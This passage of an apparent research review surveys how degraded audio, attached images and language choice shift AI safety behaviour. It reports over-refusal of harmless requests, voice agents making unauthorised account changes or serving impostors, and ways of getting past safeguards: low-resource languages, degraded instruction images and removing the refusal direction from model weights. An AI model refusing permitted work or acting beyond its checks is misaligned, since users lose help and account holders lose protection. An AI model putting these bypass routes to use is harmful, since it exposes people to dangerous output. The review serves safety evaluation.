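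A call passed if the caller reached the right outcome and the agent made no serious mistake, such as a very slow reply or false information. For an impostor, the right outcome was to get no information and make no changes. The researchers also counted critical failures, in which an agent changed an account without the required checks or served an impostor. The table shows six of the 13 agents, which differed only in their language model and how long they waited before replying.

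| Language model | Calls passed | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, longest wait | 45% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% | 1 |

The two Claude models passed fewer calls than the two larger Qwen models but had no critical failures. They lost most of their points for slow replies, which were partly due to the researchers reaching them through a remote service. Without the timing failures, about 65% of their calls would have passed. A company choosing an agent by overall score would have preferred the larger Qwen models, which made dozens of unauthorised changes.

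Across the 13 agents, impostors obtained account details or a change 40 times in 117 calls, a success rate of about a third, assuming no call was counted twice. The agents turned away verified account holders only twice in another 117 calls.

Baali and Raj do not break these failures down by acoustic condition, so the phone line's effect on them is unknown. A phone line's narrow bandwidth can obscure features that voice-recognition software uses to identify a speaker. But the researchers set their voice check's threshold so that it accepted the account holder and rejected every impostor in all three conditions. The impostors therefore succeeded because agents skipped the check or ignored its result. With a less carefully tuned check, a bad line could lead to more failures of both kinds.

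The effect on overall pass rates was small. On average, agents passed about 27% of the 102 clean calls and 26% of the 204 calls with telephone or background-voice audio. The clean-call figure was calculated from the paper's scores for all 306 calls and for the 204 degraded ones. Individual agents varied more, and slow replies caused so many failures that they may have masked an effect of the audio. The averages also combine telephone audio and background voices, so they don't show the effect of each. The test left out weak mobile connections, which caused far more trouble than G.711 in *Q-BWE*.

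The worst-served group of speakers had a pass rate up to 15.3 points below that of the reference voice. Each group had only 75 to 81 calls per agent, so chance could account for part of this gap.

There is little evidence about what voice agents did on a call. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that 13 checked the agent's actions or their results in an outside system. Thirty-five tested how agents recover from a disruption, and 10 of those varied the acoustic conditions.

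### Does it help to clean the audio first?

Removing noise from a recording before transcribing it can make the problem worse. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) took 2,974 recordings of real people giving commands to a voice assistant. They degraded the recordings, treated some with enhancement software and transcribed them all with Whisper. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then sorted each transcript into one of 77 intents, such as booking a train ticket. The table shows how often the intent differed from the one assigned to the original recording.

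| Audio | Intent changed |
|---|---|
| Background noise, untreated | 13.5% |
| Background noise, treated with MetricGAN+ | 31.8% |
| Echo, untreated | 83.6% |
| Echo, treated with an echo canceller | 40.4% |
| Reverberation, treated | 10.8% |

MetricGAN+, a noise remover, more than doubled the share of requests whose intent changed. For example, "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go", and "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you". Yet it slightly improved a standard measure of how good the audio sounds, which it had been trained to raise.

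Some changed intents were corrections, because Gemini had misclassified the original recording. But Gemini went from a correct intent to a wrong one in 18.9% of recordings after MetricGAN+, compared with 6.0% when the noise was left in. A second speech recogniser also did worse after MetricGAN+ than with the untreated noise.

Fela and Mowlaee did not test harmful requests, but their examples suggest that the more likely safety failure is mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one. Nearly half of the intents that became wrong after enhancement fell into two catch-all categories, for greetings and odd remarks. If enhancement does the same to a harmful request, a safety filter will receive a harmless pleasantry and let it pass. The model's reply will then be useless instead of dangerous, and a test that doesn't check comprehension could count it as safe.

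Other treatments did better. The echo canceller halved the share of changed intents. Without it, Whisper often transcribed the louder sound from the loudspeaker instead of the user's speech, so the assistant received somebody else's words. The share was low for treated reverberation, but the study has no result for untreated reverberation, so it does not show whether the treatment helped.

Processing the sound for another purpose can also lose information. *AegisVox* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested software that disguises the speakers' voices in recorded medical conversations. An AI judge found 97.0% of the clinical facts in new transcripts of the original audio, but only 77.9% after the software had changed the voices. The speech recogniser or the judge may have caused some of the loss, so a listener might miss fewer facts.

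Software that isolates the caller's voice can help when other people are talking nearby. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, trained such software for call centres. Without it, a speech recogniser got 23.2% of the words wrong in recordings with a second voice in the room, mostly because it transcribed the other person. Across nine sets of test recordings, the software cut the average error rate from 46.8% to 14.8%.

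But the software also removed some of what callers said when nobody else was talking. An earlier version deleted 23% of what a lone caller said in the first three seconds, because its training examples had never begun with someone already speaking. Zolkepli fixed most of this, but the released version still introduces errors into clean calls. The opening words of a request can determine whether it sounds dangerous. If someone asks "How do I avoid taking a fatal dose of paracetamol?" and the software deletes the first four words, the model receives only "taking a fatal dose of paracetamol".

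## Do blurred, blank or damaged images change what a model refuses?

An image could affect whether a model refuses a request in three ways. The model may become more cautious because an image is attached, whatever it shows. Poor image quality may make the model more or less willing to answer. Damage may hide the detail that makes the request dangerous, as when blur makes a prescription unrecognisable.

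There is good evidence that attaching an image changes what at least some models refuse, but little evidence on the effect of image quality, and very little of that concerns harmful requests. The image-generator filters discussed earlier don't provide evidence on image quality, because they work on text prompts.

### Attaching a blank canvas

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, isolated the effect of attaching an image to a request. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image. Every request in a condition came with the same file, so the image contained no information about any particular request. An AI judge then classified each reply as a refusal or not.

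The researchers used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contains everyday instructions, the borderline set contains requests that sound harmful, and the third set covers the same topics as a set of harmful requests. The table shows false refusals without and with the canvas.

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
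| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Claude and GPT-4o mini refused more harmless questions about sensitive subjects when the canvas was attached, but they treated neutral requests the same way with or without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse more of these borderline requests.

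The borderline requests came from the top of a file sorted by topic, so they covered only deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests spread over ten topics. The increases in false refusals were slightly larger, at 52, 36 and 35 percentage points. Claude's false refusals on deception rose from 6.7% to 86.7%. GPT-4o mini's largest increase was on harmful advice, and Flash-Lite's was on sexual content.

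The judge's mistakes could account for a few of these points. In a related experiment, its refusal rates were higher than those from human labels by 4.1 points for text requests and 7.8 points for requests with images. The 3.7-point difference is far too small to explain Claude's increase. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found increases of 57, 34 and 35 points on the same replies.

### Colour, size and content

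Because a blank canvas is an unusual attachment, the researchers also tried other images unrelated to the requests, including a line drawing of a rabbit and a typed caption about a mountain landscape. The table shows the change in false refusals of borderline requests, in percentage points, compared with text alone.

| Attached image | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
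| White canvas | +31 | +23 | −5 |
| Grey canvas | +33 | +36 | 0 |
| Black canvas | +27 | +45 | +1 |
| Line drawing | +31 | +53 | +9 |
| Typed caption | +30 | +57 | +8 |
| Same caption, JPEG-compressed | +25 | +56 | +1 |

Flash-Lite refused 22 more of the 100 requests with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. The researchers tested such differences by looking only at the requests whose outcome changed. Here 22 changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way. If colour had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss, so the probability of all 22 going the same way is

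$$p=2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22}\approx 0.0000005$$

Chance therefore can't explain the result, but it comes from one model and one file of each colour. Colour made little difference to GPT-4o mini or to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model. Larger canvases raised Qwen3-VL-8B's false refusals more. A white canvas 256 pixels square raised them by 23 points, and one 1,536 pixels square raised them by 36. Grey and black canvases showed the same upward trend.

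### Text length, hosting and instructions

A large image adds many tokens to the input, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether longer input alone makes a model refuse more. They added a repeated filler sentence to the requests instead of an image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline requests both on their own and with about 2,310 tokens of filler, but 86% with a canvas that took up about the same number of tokens.

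Filters that companies place around their models cannot explain all of the refusals. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B themselves with no filter, and the canvas still raised its false refusals by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. They also ran another open model, Gemma 3 12B, both through a commercial host and on their own machines, and its refusal rates differed by at most 3 points between the two. That comparison is less informative because the canvas raised Gemma's refusals by only 7 points in both setups. It remains unknown how much the companies' own filters contribute to the results for Claude, GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite.

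Telling the models to ignore the image as a placeholder that carried no information reduced the increase only a little, from 54 to 42 points for Claude, from 30 to 23 for GPT-4o mini and from 23 to 17 for Flash-Lite.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the canvas alone had no effect, but the canvas plus the same instruction raised false refusals from 15% to 47%. Without an image, the model refused 14% of requests with no added instruction, 24% when told to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when also told that any attached file was a placeholder. A developer who adds such an instruction to reduce false refusals could therefore increase them, even for users who attach nothing.

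### Models without the effect

Of seven open models, only Qwen3-VL-8B showed a clear increase in false refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B showed no significant change. False refusals rose slightly in Gemma and fell slightly in the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it had the largest effect of five models in an initial scan, so it is not typical of open models. Its two predecessors, of similar size, showed increases of 8 points and 1 point, neither statistically significant. The developer changed the training data, the image encoder and the safety training between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, so this comparison can't show what caused the larger effect.

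### Does the extra caution prevent harm?

The canvas also reduced harmful answers. On a set of harmful requests built the same way as the borderline ones, the harmful-response rate fell from 18% to 0% for Claude, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini, though the GPT-4o mini drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14% to 13%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the requests are harmful and how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta_F$ the rise in false refusals and $\Delta_H$ the fall in harmful answers. The extra caution breaks even when a harmful answer is $k$ times as bad as a false refusal, where

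$$k=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\Delta_F}{\Delta_H}$$

For Claude, $\Delta_F/\Delta_H$ is 51/18, or about 2.8. If 1% of requests are harmful, one harmful answer would have to be about 280 times as bad as one false refusal for the two changes to balance.

That figure probably makes the trade-off look worse than it is. The 51-point rise applies to borderline requests, and Claude's refusals of neutral requests did not rise. The relevant figure is therefore the share of sensitive requests that are harmful, which must be higher than the share of all requests that are harmful. If 10% of sensitive requests are harmful, the break-even ratio falls to about 26. Zhang and colleagues measured neither share and draw no conclusion about whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

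The canvas raised the harmful-response rate in two open models, from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one example, a model given no image called a phishing request illegal before answering it, but with the canvas it went straight to "Here is a detailed guide". The effect was the opposite in Claude, so testing one model doesn't show whether images make other models safer.

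### The case for caution about images

Zhang and colleagues think this caution could be reasonable, because people may attach images more often when they are asking for something risky. An attachment would then be evidence that the request is risky. The study has no data on real users, so it can't test this.

They reply that a model following such a rule should respond the same way to every image that contains no information. A black canvas gives no more information about a request than a white one, yet Flash-Lite refused far more often with the black one. They add that an instruction to ignore the image removed only part of the effect, that one model reacted to a file that did not exist, and that the effect reverses in some models. They conclude that the models have learned a shortcut.

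The reply is convincing for Flash-Lite but weaker for GPT-4o mini, whose increase stayed between 25 and 33 points whatever the researchers attached, roughly as it would if the model followed a consistent rule about attachments. The reversal in Pixtral doesn't count against such a rule either, since one model's policy can be sensible even if another's is not. The objection for GPT-4o mini is more that it refuses too many acceptable requests for the safety it gains, because on these test sets the canvas led to 34 more false refusals per 100 borderline requests and at most five fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful ones.

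### Ordinary and harmful photographs

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers photographs, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Ten open models received 472 plainly harmful requests with no image, a blank image, an ordinary photograph or a harmful picture. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

| Model | No image | Blank | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture |
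|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

An ordinary photograph raised refusals in seven of the ten models, usually by less than 3 percentage points. Most of the models already refused over 90% of these requests as text, so their refusal rates could not rise much further. Borderline requests would probably show a larger effect.

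Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused much less often when given a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where it changed from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first. The picture may have made the request seem like a question about what was on the screen.

The study also paired harmful pictures with unrelated harmless questions. The models refused 3.5% to 41.6% of these questions, compared with 0.9% to 6.1% of the same questions without an image. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this increase could come from the presence of an image rather than its harmful content.

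### Blur and uncertainty

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, used blur to test whether models refuse questions about photographs because they can't see the image well enough. They gave three open models harmless questions about everyday photographs, such as whether there was a fork in the picture. Each model answered once under a normal instruction and once when told to be safe and cautious and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible.

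Given the same unblurred photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B declined no questions under the normal instruction, but the cautious instruction made it decline 32% in one test set and 56% in another. Its answer to the fork question changed from "Yes" to "Not visible".

The researchers then blurred each photograph heavily and measured how much this changed the model's score for the first token of its original reply:

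$$V=z_{\text{clear}}-z_{\text{blurred}}$$

If the token scored 12 with the clear photograph and 9 with the blurred one, $V$ would be 3, so the photograph had helped to produce the reply. A value near zero would mean that the photograph had little effect. The photograph influenced refusals as well as answers. Two measures of uncertainty, based on how probability was spread over the possible next tokens, were also similar for both. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that uncertainty doesn't explain the refusals and that the models could often recognise the answer they declined to give.

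That conclusion goes somewhat further than the blur results. When a model declines, the token measured is the start of the refusal, such as "Not". If the photograph influenced that token, then the refusal depended on the picture, but this would also be true if the model had judged the picture inadequate. Similarly, a model can be certain that it will write "Not visible" and still be unsure whether there is a fork.

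Better evidence comes from an experiment that weakened the refusal signal inside Qwen3-VL-8B, using a direction like those in the language studies. On one set of everyday questions, the share the model declined fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. Most of the answers it had withheld were therefore right, and some of its caution was needless. On a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. These extra answers were no better than guessing, so some of the model's caution seems to have held back guesses.

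Gupta and Chakraborty used blur to probe the models but don't report how often the models refused questions about blurred photographs. Their "refusals" are failures to answer harmless questions about pictures, which is different from declining to help with something dangerous.

### Compression, noise and false refusals

The best direct evidence on compression comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with an image of a typed caption. Attaching the uncompressed image raised false refusals by 30 points in GPT-4o mini and 57 in Flash-Lite. With the compressed image, the increases were 25 and 56 points, so compression made little difference. But large type on a white background stays legible when compressed, so a dark photograph of a medicine label might give a different result.

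Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested three older models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) on real photographs. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity and asked harmless questions. The models declined to answer more often when the damage was severe, which the researchers consider desirable if the picture is unreadable.

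They also found eight cases in which Gemini's safety settings blocked a harmless picture, probably because the system misclassified the distortion as explicit content. That is about 0.8% of the roughly 1,040 pictures Gemini received in the two relevant experiments. Overconfidence was more common. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, then, with the same confidence, reported nothing unusual in a noisier copy.

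Harmful text in an undamaged image can also lead a model to decline an ordinary task. In *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), models only had to describe images that contained a harmful written instruction. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time, GPT-5 refused 3% and three Gemini models refused between 9% and 14%. When the written instruction was harmless, each of these models refused less than 1% of the time. It is debatable whether GPT-4.1's refusals were mistakes, since a full description would repeat the harmful instruction.

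General benchmarks of image damage cover far more conditions but don't test refusals. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on images with 19 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and bad weather. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4 to 12 points. Damage turned 23% of the originally correct answers into wrong ones and 10% of the wrong ones into correct ones. The researchers selected questions that were sensitive to damage, so these rates are higher than for ordinary questions. Even when an answer stayed correct, the model's support for it often weakened, which can't be detected from final answers alone.

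### When damage hides the danger

Direct tests of harmful requests with compressed or low-light photographs are scarce, and none of these studies includes one. The closest is *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026), which studied deliberate attacks and found that degrading images of written instructions can weaken safeguards. Its results may not apply to photographs of objects or scenes.

Li and colleagues showed ten models an image of a harmful activity and asked for the steps to perform it, without naming the activity in the text prompt. All ten refused more often when the image contained the harmful request in writing than when it depicted the harm. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the time when the request was written and 57.8% when the harm was depicted. If refusals depend this heavily on legible words, blur that makes a label unreadable could make a model less likely to refuse while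 leaving enough of the picture for it to help.

A model may decline a request with a damaged photograph simply because it can't make out the picture. Detecting this would take a comprehension check. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses one that scores recognition of the hazard separately, so a "blind refusal", which shows no sign that the model recognised the danger, does not count as genuine.

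Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested whether models detect danger in street scenes. They darkened the photographs, added motion blur or covered part of the view. For each photograph, they recorded whether a model missed any kind of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, and whether it correctly judged if it was safe to drive forward. The table shows some results for CLIP, the text-and-image model from the typing-error control. CLIP picks objects from a list instead of writing a description.

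| Photograph | Missed a critical object | Wrong safety judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 94% | 58% |
| Very dark | 94% | 78% |
| Moderate motion blur | 100% | 24% |
| Severe motion blur | 96% | 36% |
| Quarter of the view covered | 84% | 32% |

CLIP missed something important in nearly every undamaged photograph, so damage could hardly raise that rate. Qwen2-VL, which writes its own answers, missed something important in 72% of undamaged photographs and 86% of severely blurred ones.

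CLIP made more errors in its safety judgements in the dark but far fewer under heavy blur. Cheng and Li attribute this to unstable judgement rather than robustness, which is plausible because CLIP still missed critical objects. If most of the scenes were unsafe, a model that was more likely to label blurred images "unsafe" would score well without detecting objects any better.

Qwen2-VL's safety judgements were wrong at least 98% of the time in every condition, mostly because of how the researchers scored its replies. They counted every unclear reply as wrong, and only 4% of its replies about undamaged photographs contained a clear yes or no. They also showed an unnamed GPT model several versions of an image of a junction full of cyclists and pedestrians. It judged the junction unsafe to enter in every version except one, in which a large black block covered the middle of the view and it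 answered "uncertain". The scoring rule would count that answer as an error, although a driver who couldn't see the road would be right to stop.

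## Who bears the cost of uneven safety, and who can exploit it?

A safeguard that works better for some people than for others can harm users by denying them help that others get or by leaving them without protection that others have. For example, a Vietnamese speaker might ask how to dispose of leftover painkillers and be refused, while a Somali speaker in crisis might ask about an overdose and get instructions.

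A false refusal harms the person who asked, while a harmful answer often harms somebody else, who may not speak the language of the request. If a model writes a convincing scam in Hausa, most of the victims will be Hausa speakers, but instructions for making a poison are as dangerous in Hausa as in English.

The people who lose protection are not always the people whose harmless requests are refused. The models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* refused only about half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but still answered about nine in ten harmless ones, so speakers of low-resource languages mainly lost protection. Qwen refused about 40% of harmless requests in Yoruba and failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones, so Yoruba speakers suffered both harms. By contrast, the image-prompt filter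 NSFW-T blocked more prompts in African American English, both harmful and harmless.

Speakers of a well-resourced language can also face extra refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that small open models wrongly refused more often in Spanish when people asked them to remove the hate from hateful text. The paper attributes these refusals largely to swear words.

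### What safety training costs in six languages

A refusal count misses answers that are merely worse than they could have been. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure the whole loss. For a language $L$, they define Safety Cost as the probability that a version of the model without safety training gives a more helpful answer to a harmless request than the ordinary version does:

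$$\text{Cost}_L=P(M_{\text{without}}\succ M_{\text{with}}\mid L)$$

The symbol ≻ means "is more helpful than". Two equally helpful versions would score 50%. Subtracting the loss of helpfulness in English gives the extra loss from using another language.

The requests came from three test sets of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The researchers took 100 from each set and used GPT-4o to translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then compared the two versions' answers, with instructions to prefer the more useful one and give no credit for refusing. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked some of the comparisons. When they and GPT-5-mini both picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

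The table shows the average Safety Cost over the three test sets.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 43.8% | 45.0% |

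Yoon and colleagues found that average Safety Cost was higher in the other five languages than in English by 19.3 percentage points for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points for Qwen2.5. The difference was only 0.6 points for Llama, and for Qwen3 Safety Cost was 10.3 points lower in the other languages. The paper's conclusion that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" is therefore true of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but not of every model tested.

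The paper also describes a "double penalty", in which a language has a higher cost than English and gets less protection in return. It measures protection by how much less often the ordinary version of a model gives unsafe replies to harmful requests than the version without safety training. The paper says most of the non-English languages face this double penalty, but its figures show it in only 9 of the 20 combinations of language and model.

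The label is misleading for one of the nine, Thai in Qwen2.5. The ordinary model gave unsafe replies to 3.2% of harmful requests in Thai and 6.7% in English, so Thai speakers were better protected. The fall was smaller in Thai only because the other version was less harmful in that language. If protection is measured by the unsafe replies users face, eight combinations remain. Three are in Llama, where the extra cost is under five points. Four are in Gemma-3, where the extra cost is large but the unsafe rate is at most 2.9 points above the English one, a difference that could be chance.

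A low cost can also be a sign of weak safeguards. Qwen3 had a low cost in Korean, but it gave unsafe replies to 10.2% of harmful Korean requests, compared with 6.7% in English. With its reasoning mode on, it refused 9% of the hardest harmless requests in Korean and 17% in English. Korean speakers therefore got more answers to both harmful and harmless requests, as one would expect if the safeguards often failed to engage. Yoon and colleagues apply this explanation to Qwen3's low costs in general, but it doesn't fit Thai, where the unsafe rate was the same as in English.

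### Worse answers without a refusal

Refusals explain only part of the Safety Cost. On the hardest test set, differences in Safety Cost closely followed differences in refusals, but on the other two they remained even though the models seldom refused. On one of these two, Gemma-3's refusal rate was 5 percentage points higher in Korean than in English (6% versus 1%), while its Safety Cost was 25.5 points higher (33.0% versus 7.5%).

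To find out what the losing answers lacked, the researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for pairs in which both versions had answered. The most common reasons were that the better answer had more usable steps or examples, or covered more of the subject. Accuracy and clear structure came next.

In one pair about how to test security cameras, the ordinary Qwen2.5 listed ten checks and the other version listed fourteen, including the link to the alarm system. Nothing in the longer list is sensitive, so the difference could be normal variation between two answers. The judge also gave much the same reasons in every language. These show which qualities it favoured, but they don't explain why Korean answers lost more than English ones.

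### How good is the stand-in?

Developers do not normally release versions of their models without safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore used modified copies of the four models. The makers of these copies had removed the refusal direction from the weights. This method needs no new training data, which could have introduced other differences. It also works across languages. Ivanova found that removing the English refusal direction from a Qwen model raised its rate of compliance with harmful Belarusian requests from about 24% to 99%.

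But an altered copy still differs from a model that never had safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the alteration is selective. It reports that removing the safety direction reduced false refusals towards zero, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as being incomplete. Safety training may also have taught a model to hedge or leave out detail, and nobody knows how much of that the alteration removes.

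The alteration can also damage a model. Gemma-3's average score on a set of general tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. Its Safety Cost of 17.5% in English means that the judge strongly preferred the ordinary model, probably in part because the altered copy wrote worse answers. The higher Safety Cost in Thai could mean that safety training disadvantages Thai speakers more, or that the alteration did more damage in English.

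The researchers have two good replies. On general tests, the alteration lowered Gemma-3's score by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other languages, so it did no extra damage in English. They also compared the two versions on 300 ordinary instructions that don't sound harmful, where Gemma-3's average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's disappeared. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from requests that trigger the safeguards. Some of it reflects longer answers, since comparing only answers of similar length reduced the gaps to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

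The stand-in is least convincing for Llama, whose altered copy gave unsafe replies to only 30% of harmful English requests, compared with 84% for Gemma-3's. Much of Llama's caution therefore remained in the copy. Two similar models would score close to 50% in every language, as Llama did, so its similar scores across languages are weak evidence that its safety training affects all languages equally.

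Yoon and colleagues also ran a check that needed no altered copy. They trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 examples plus 20,000 more, which were ordinary examples for one version and English safety examples for the other. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3, which supports using the stand-in for that family. English therefore had the highest cost in the only comparison with a model that had no safety training. The paper has no such check for Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the two models in which the cost was clearly higher in other languages than in English.

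### Users described as less educated

A model may also serve people differently because of what it can infer about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country. The table shows how often three models of the time declined to choose an answer.

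| Model | No biography | Less educated, US | Highly educated, foreign | Less educated, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused more often, and only when the user was both foreign and less educated. It declined to tell one such user on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested asking a doctor, though it answered the other users correctly. *Study*, MIT News' account of the work, attributes the higher refusal rates too broadly to "the models".

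Accuracy fell more widely, with all three models giving fewer correct answers about common misconceptions to users with less education or weaker English. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 95.6% with no user biography to 69.3% when the biography described a less educated Iranian user.

These results provide little evidence about how models respond to different dialects or languages, because the questions were always in standard English and the biographies stated the users' traits. Some biographies also imitated the user's speech, as in "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", so the effects of the stated traits and the style are hard to separate. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge may be caricatures.

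The models are also from 2024, and later work suggests that such effects can shrink. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to adopt identities, such as a Black or Muslim person, while doing simple classification tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of the time, while the later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time. But Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the time, far more than the first Gemma models. Because the study assigned identities to the models rather than to users, it is only indirect evidence about how models treat different people.

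### Why an average misleads about attackers

Ordinary users mostly write in the language they speak. An attacker can choose the language, and translation software makes that choice nearly free. The average harmful-response rate weights each condition by how much traffic it gets, but an attacker can pick the condition with the highest rate. If condition $c$ has a share $w_c$ of the harmful requests and a harmful-response rate $r_c$, then

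$$r_{\text{average}}=\sum_c w_c r_c,\qquad r_{\text{attacker}}=\max_c r_c$$

The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Share of traffic | Harmful-response rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | 1.9 points |
| B | 4% | 5% | 0.2 points |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |

The average is 2.5%, but an attacker who chooses condition C succeeds 40% of the time. A developer who wanted to improve the average would work on condition A. Halving its rate would lower the average to about 1.6% but leave the attacker's success rate at 40%. Reducing condition C's rate to 2% would lower the average only to 2.1%, but the highest success rate available to the attacker would fall to 5%.

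The average also holds only if attackers keep using the same mix of conditions. If they moved from condition A to condition C until C carried 10% of the harmful requests, the average would rise to about 5.9% without any change in the model.

Real gaps can be larger than this. In Ivanova's test, a model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92.0% in Tajik. If 1% of harmful requests were in Tajik and the rest in English, the model would fail to refuse 5.8% overall.

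Even the success rate of attacks in the worst single condition can understate the risk, because an attacker can try several. In Yong and colleagues' test of GPT-4, attacks succeeded about half the time in Zulu alone, and 79% of the time when the attacker could try several low-resource languages. A test can also overstate the worst-case rate. If attacks truly succeed 2% of the time in each of 50 languages and a developer tests 100 requests in each, at least one language will probably show a rate of 6% or more by chance.

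### What stands in the attacker's way

An attacker benefits from a missing refusal only if the answer is useful. In Dahir's study, small models refused far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, but gave only nine additional harmful answers. An attacker can translate a Somali reply back into English, but translation can't add knowledge or coherence that the reply lacked. This protection weakens as models learn more languages.

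The attacker may also face other safeguards. If a filter on the model's answers caught 90% of the harmful ones in condition C, the attacker's success rate would fall from 40% to 4%. If the filter was also weak in that language and caught only half, the attacker would still succeed 20% of the time. A developer therefore has to test the model and the filter together in each condition.

Dialects may be easier to defend in this respect than languages. The models that Abdelnasser and colleagues tested nearly always replied in Modern Standard Arabic, so a filter that checks answers would mostly have been checking the variety it was likely to handle best.

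Finally, attackers can use open models instead of commercial ones. Anyone can download the altered copies that Yoon and colleagues used, and the altered Gemma-3 gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of harmful requests in all six languages. Someone who can get the help they need from an open model of that size gains little from finding a language in which a commercial product is less safe. Such a language matters much more when the commercial model can give dangerous help that open models can't.

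### Stricter safeguards and who pays for them

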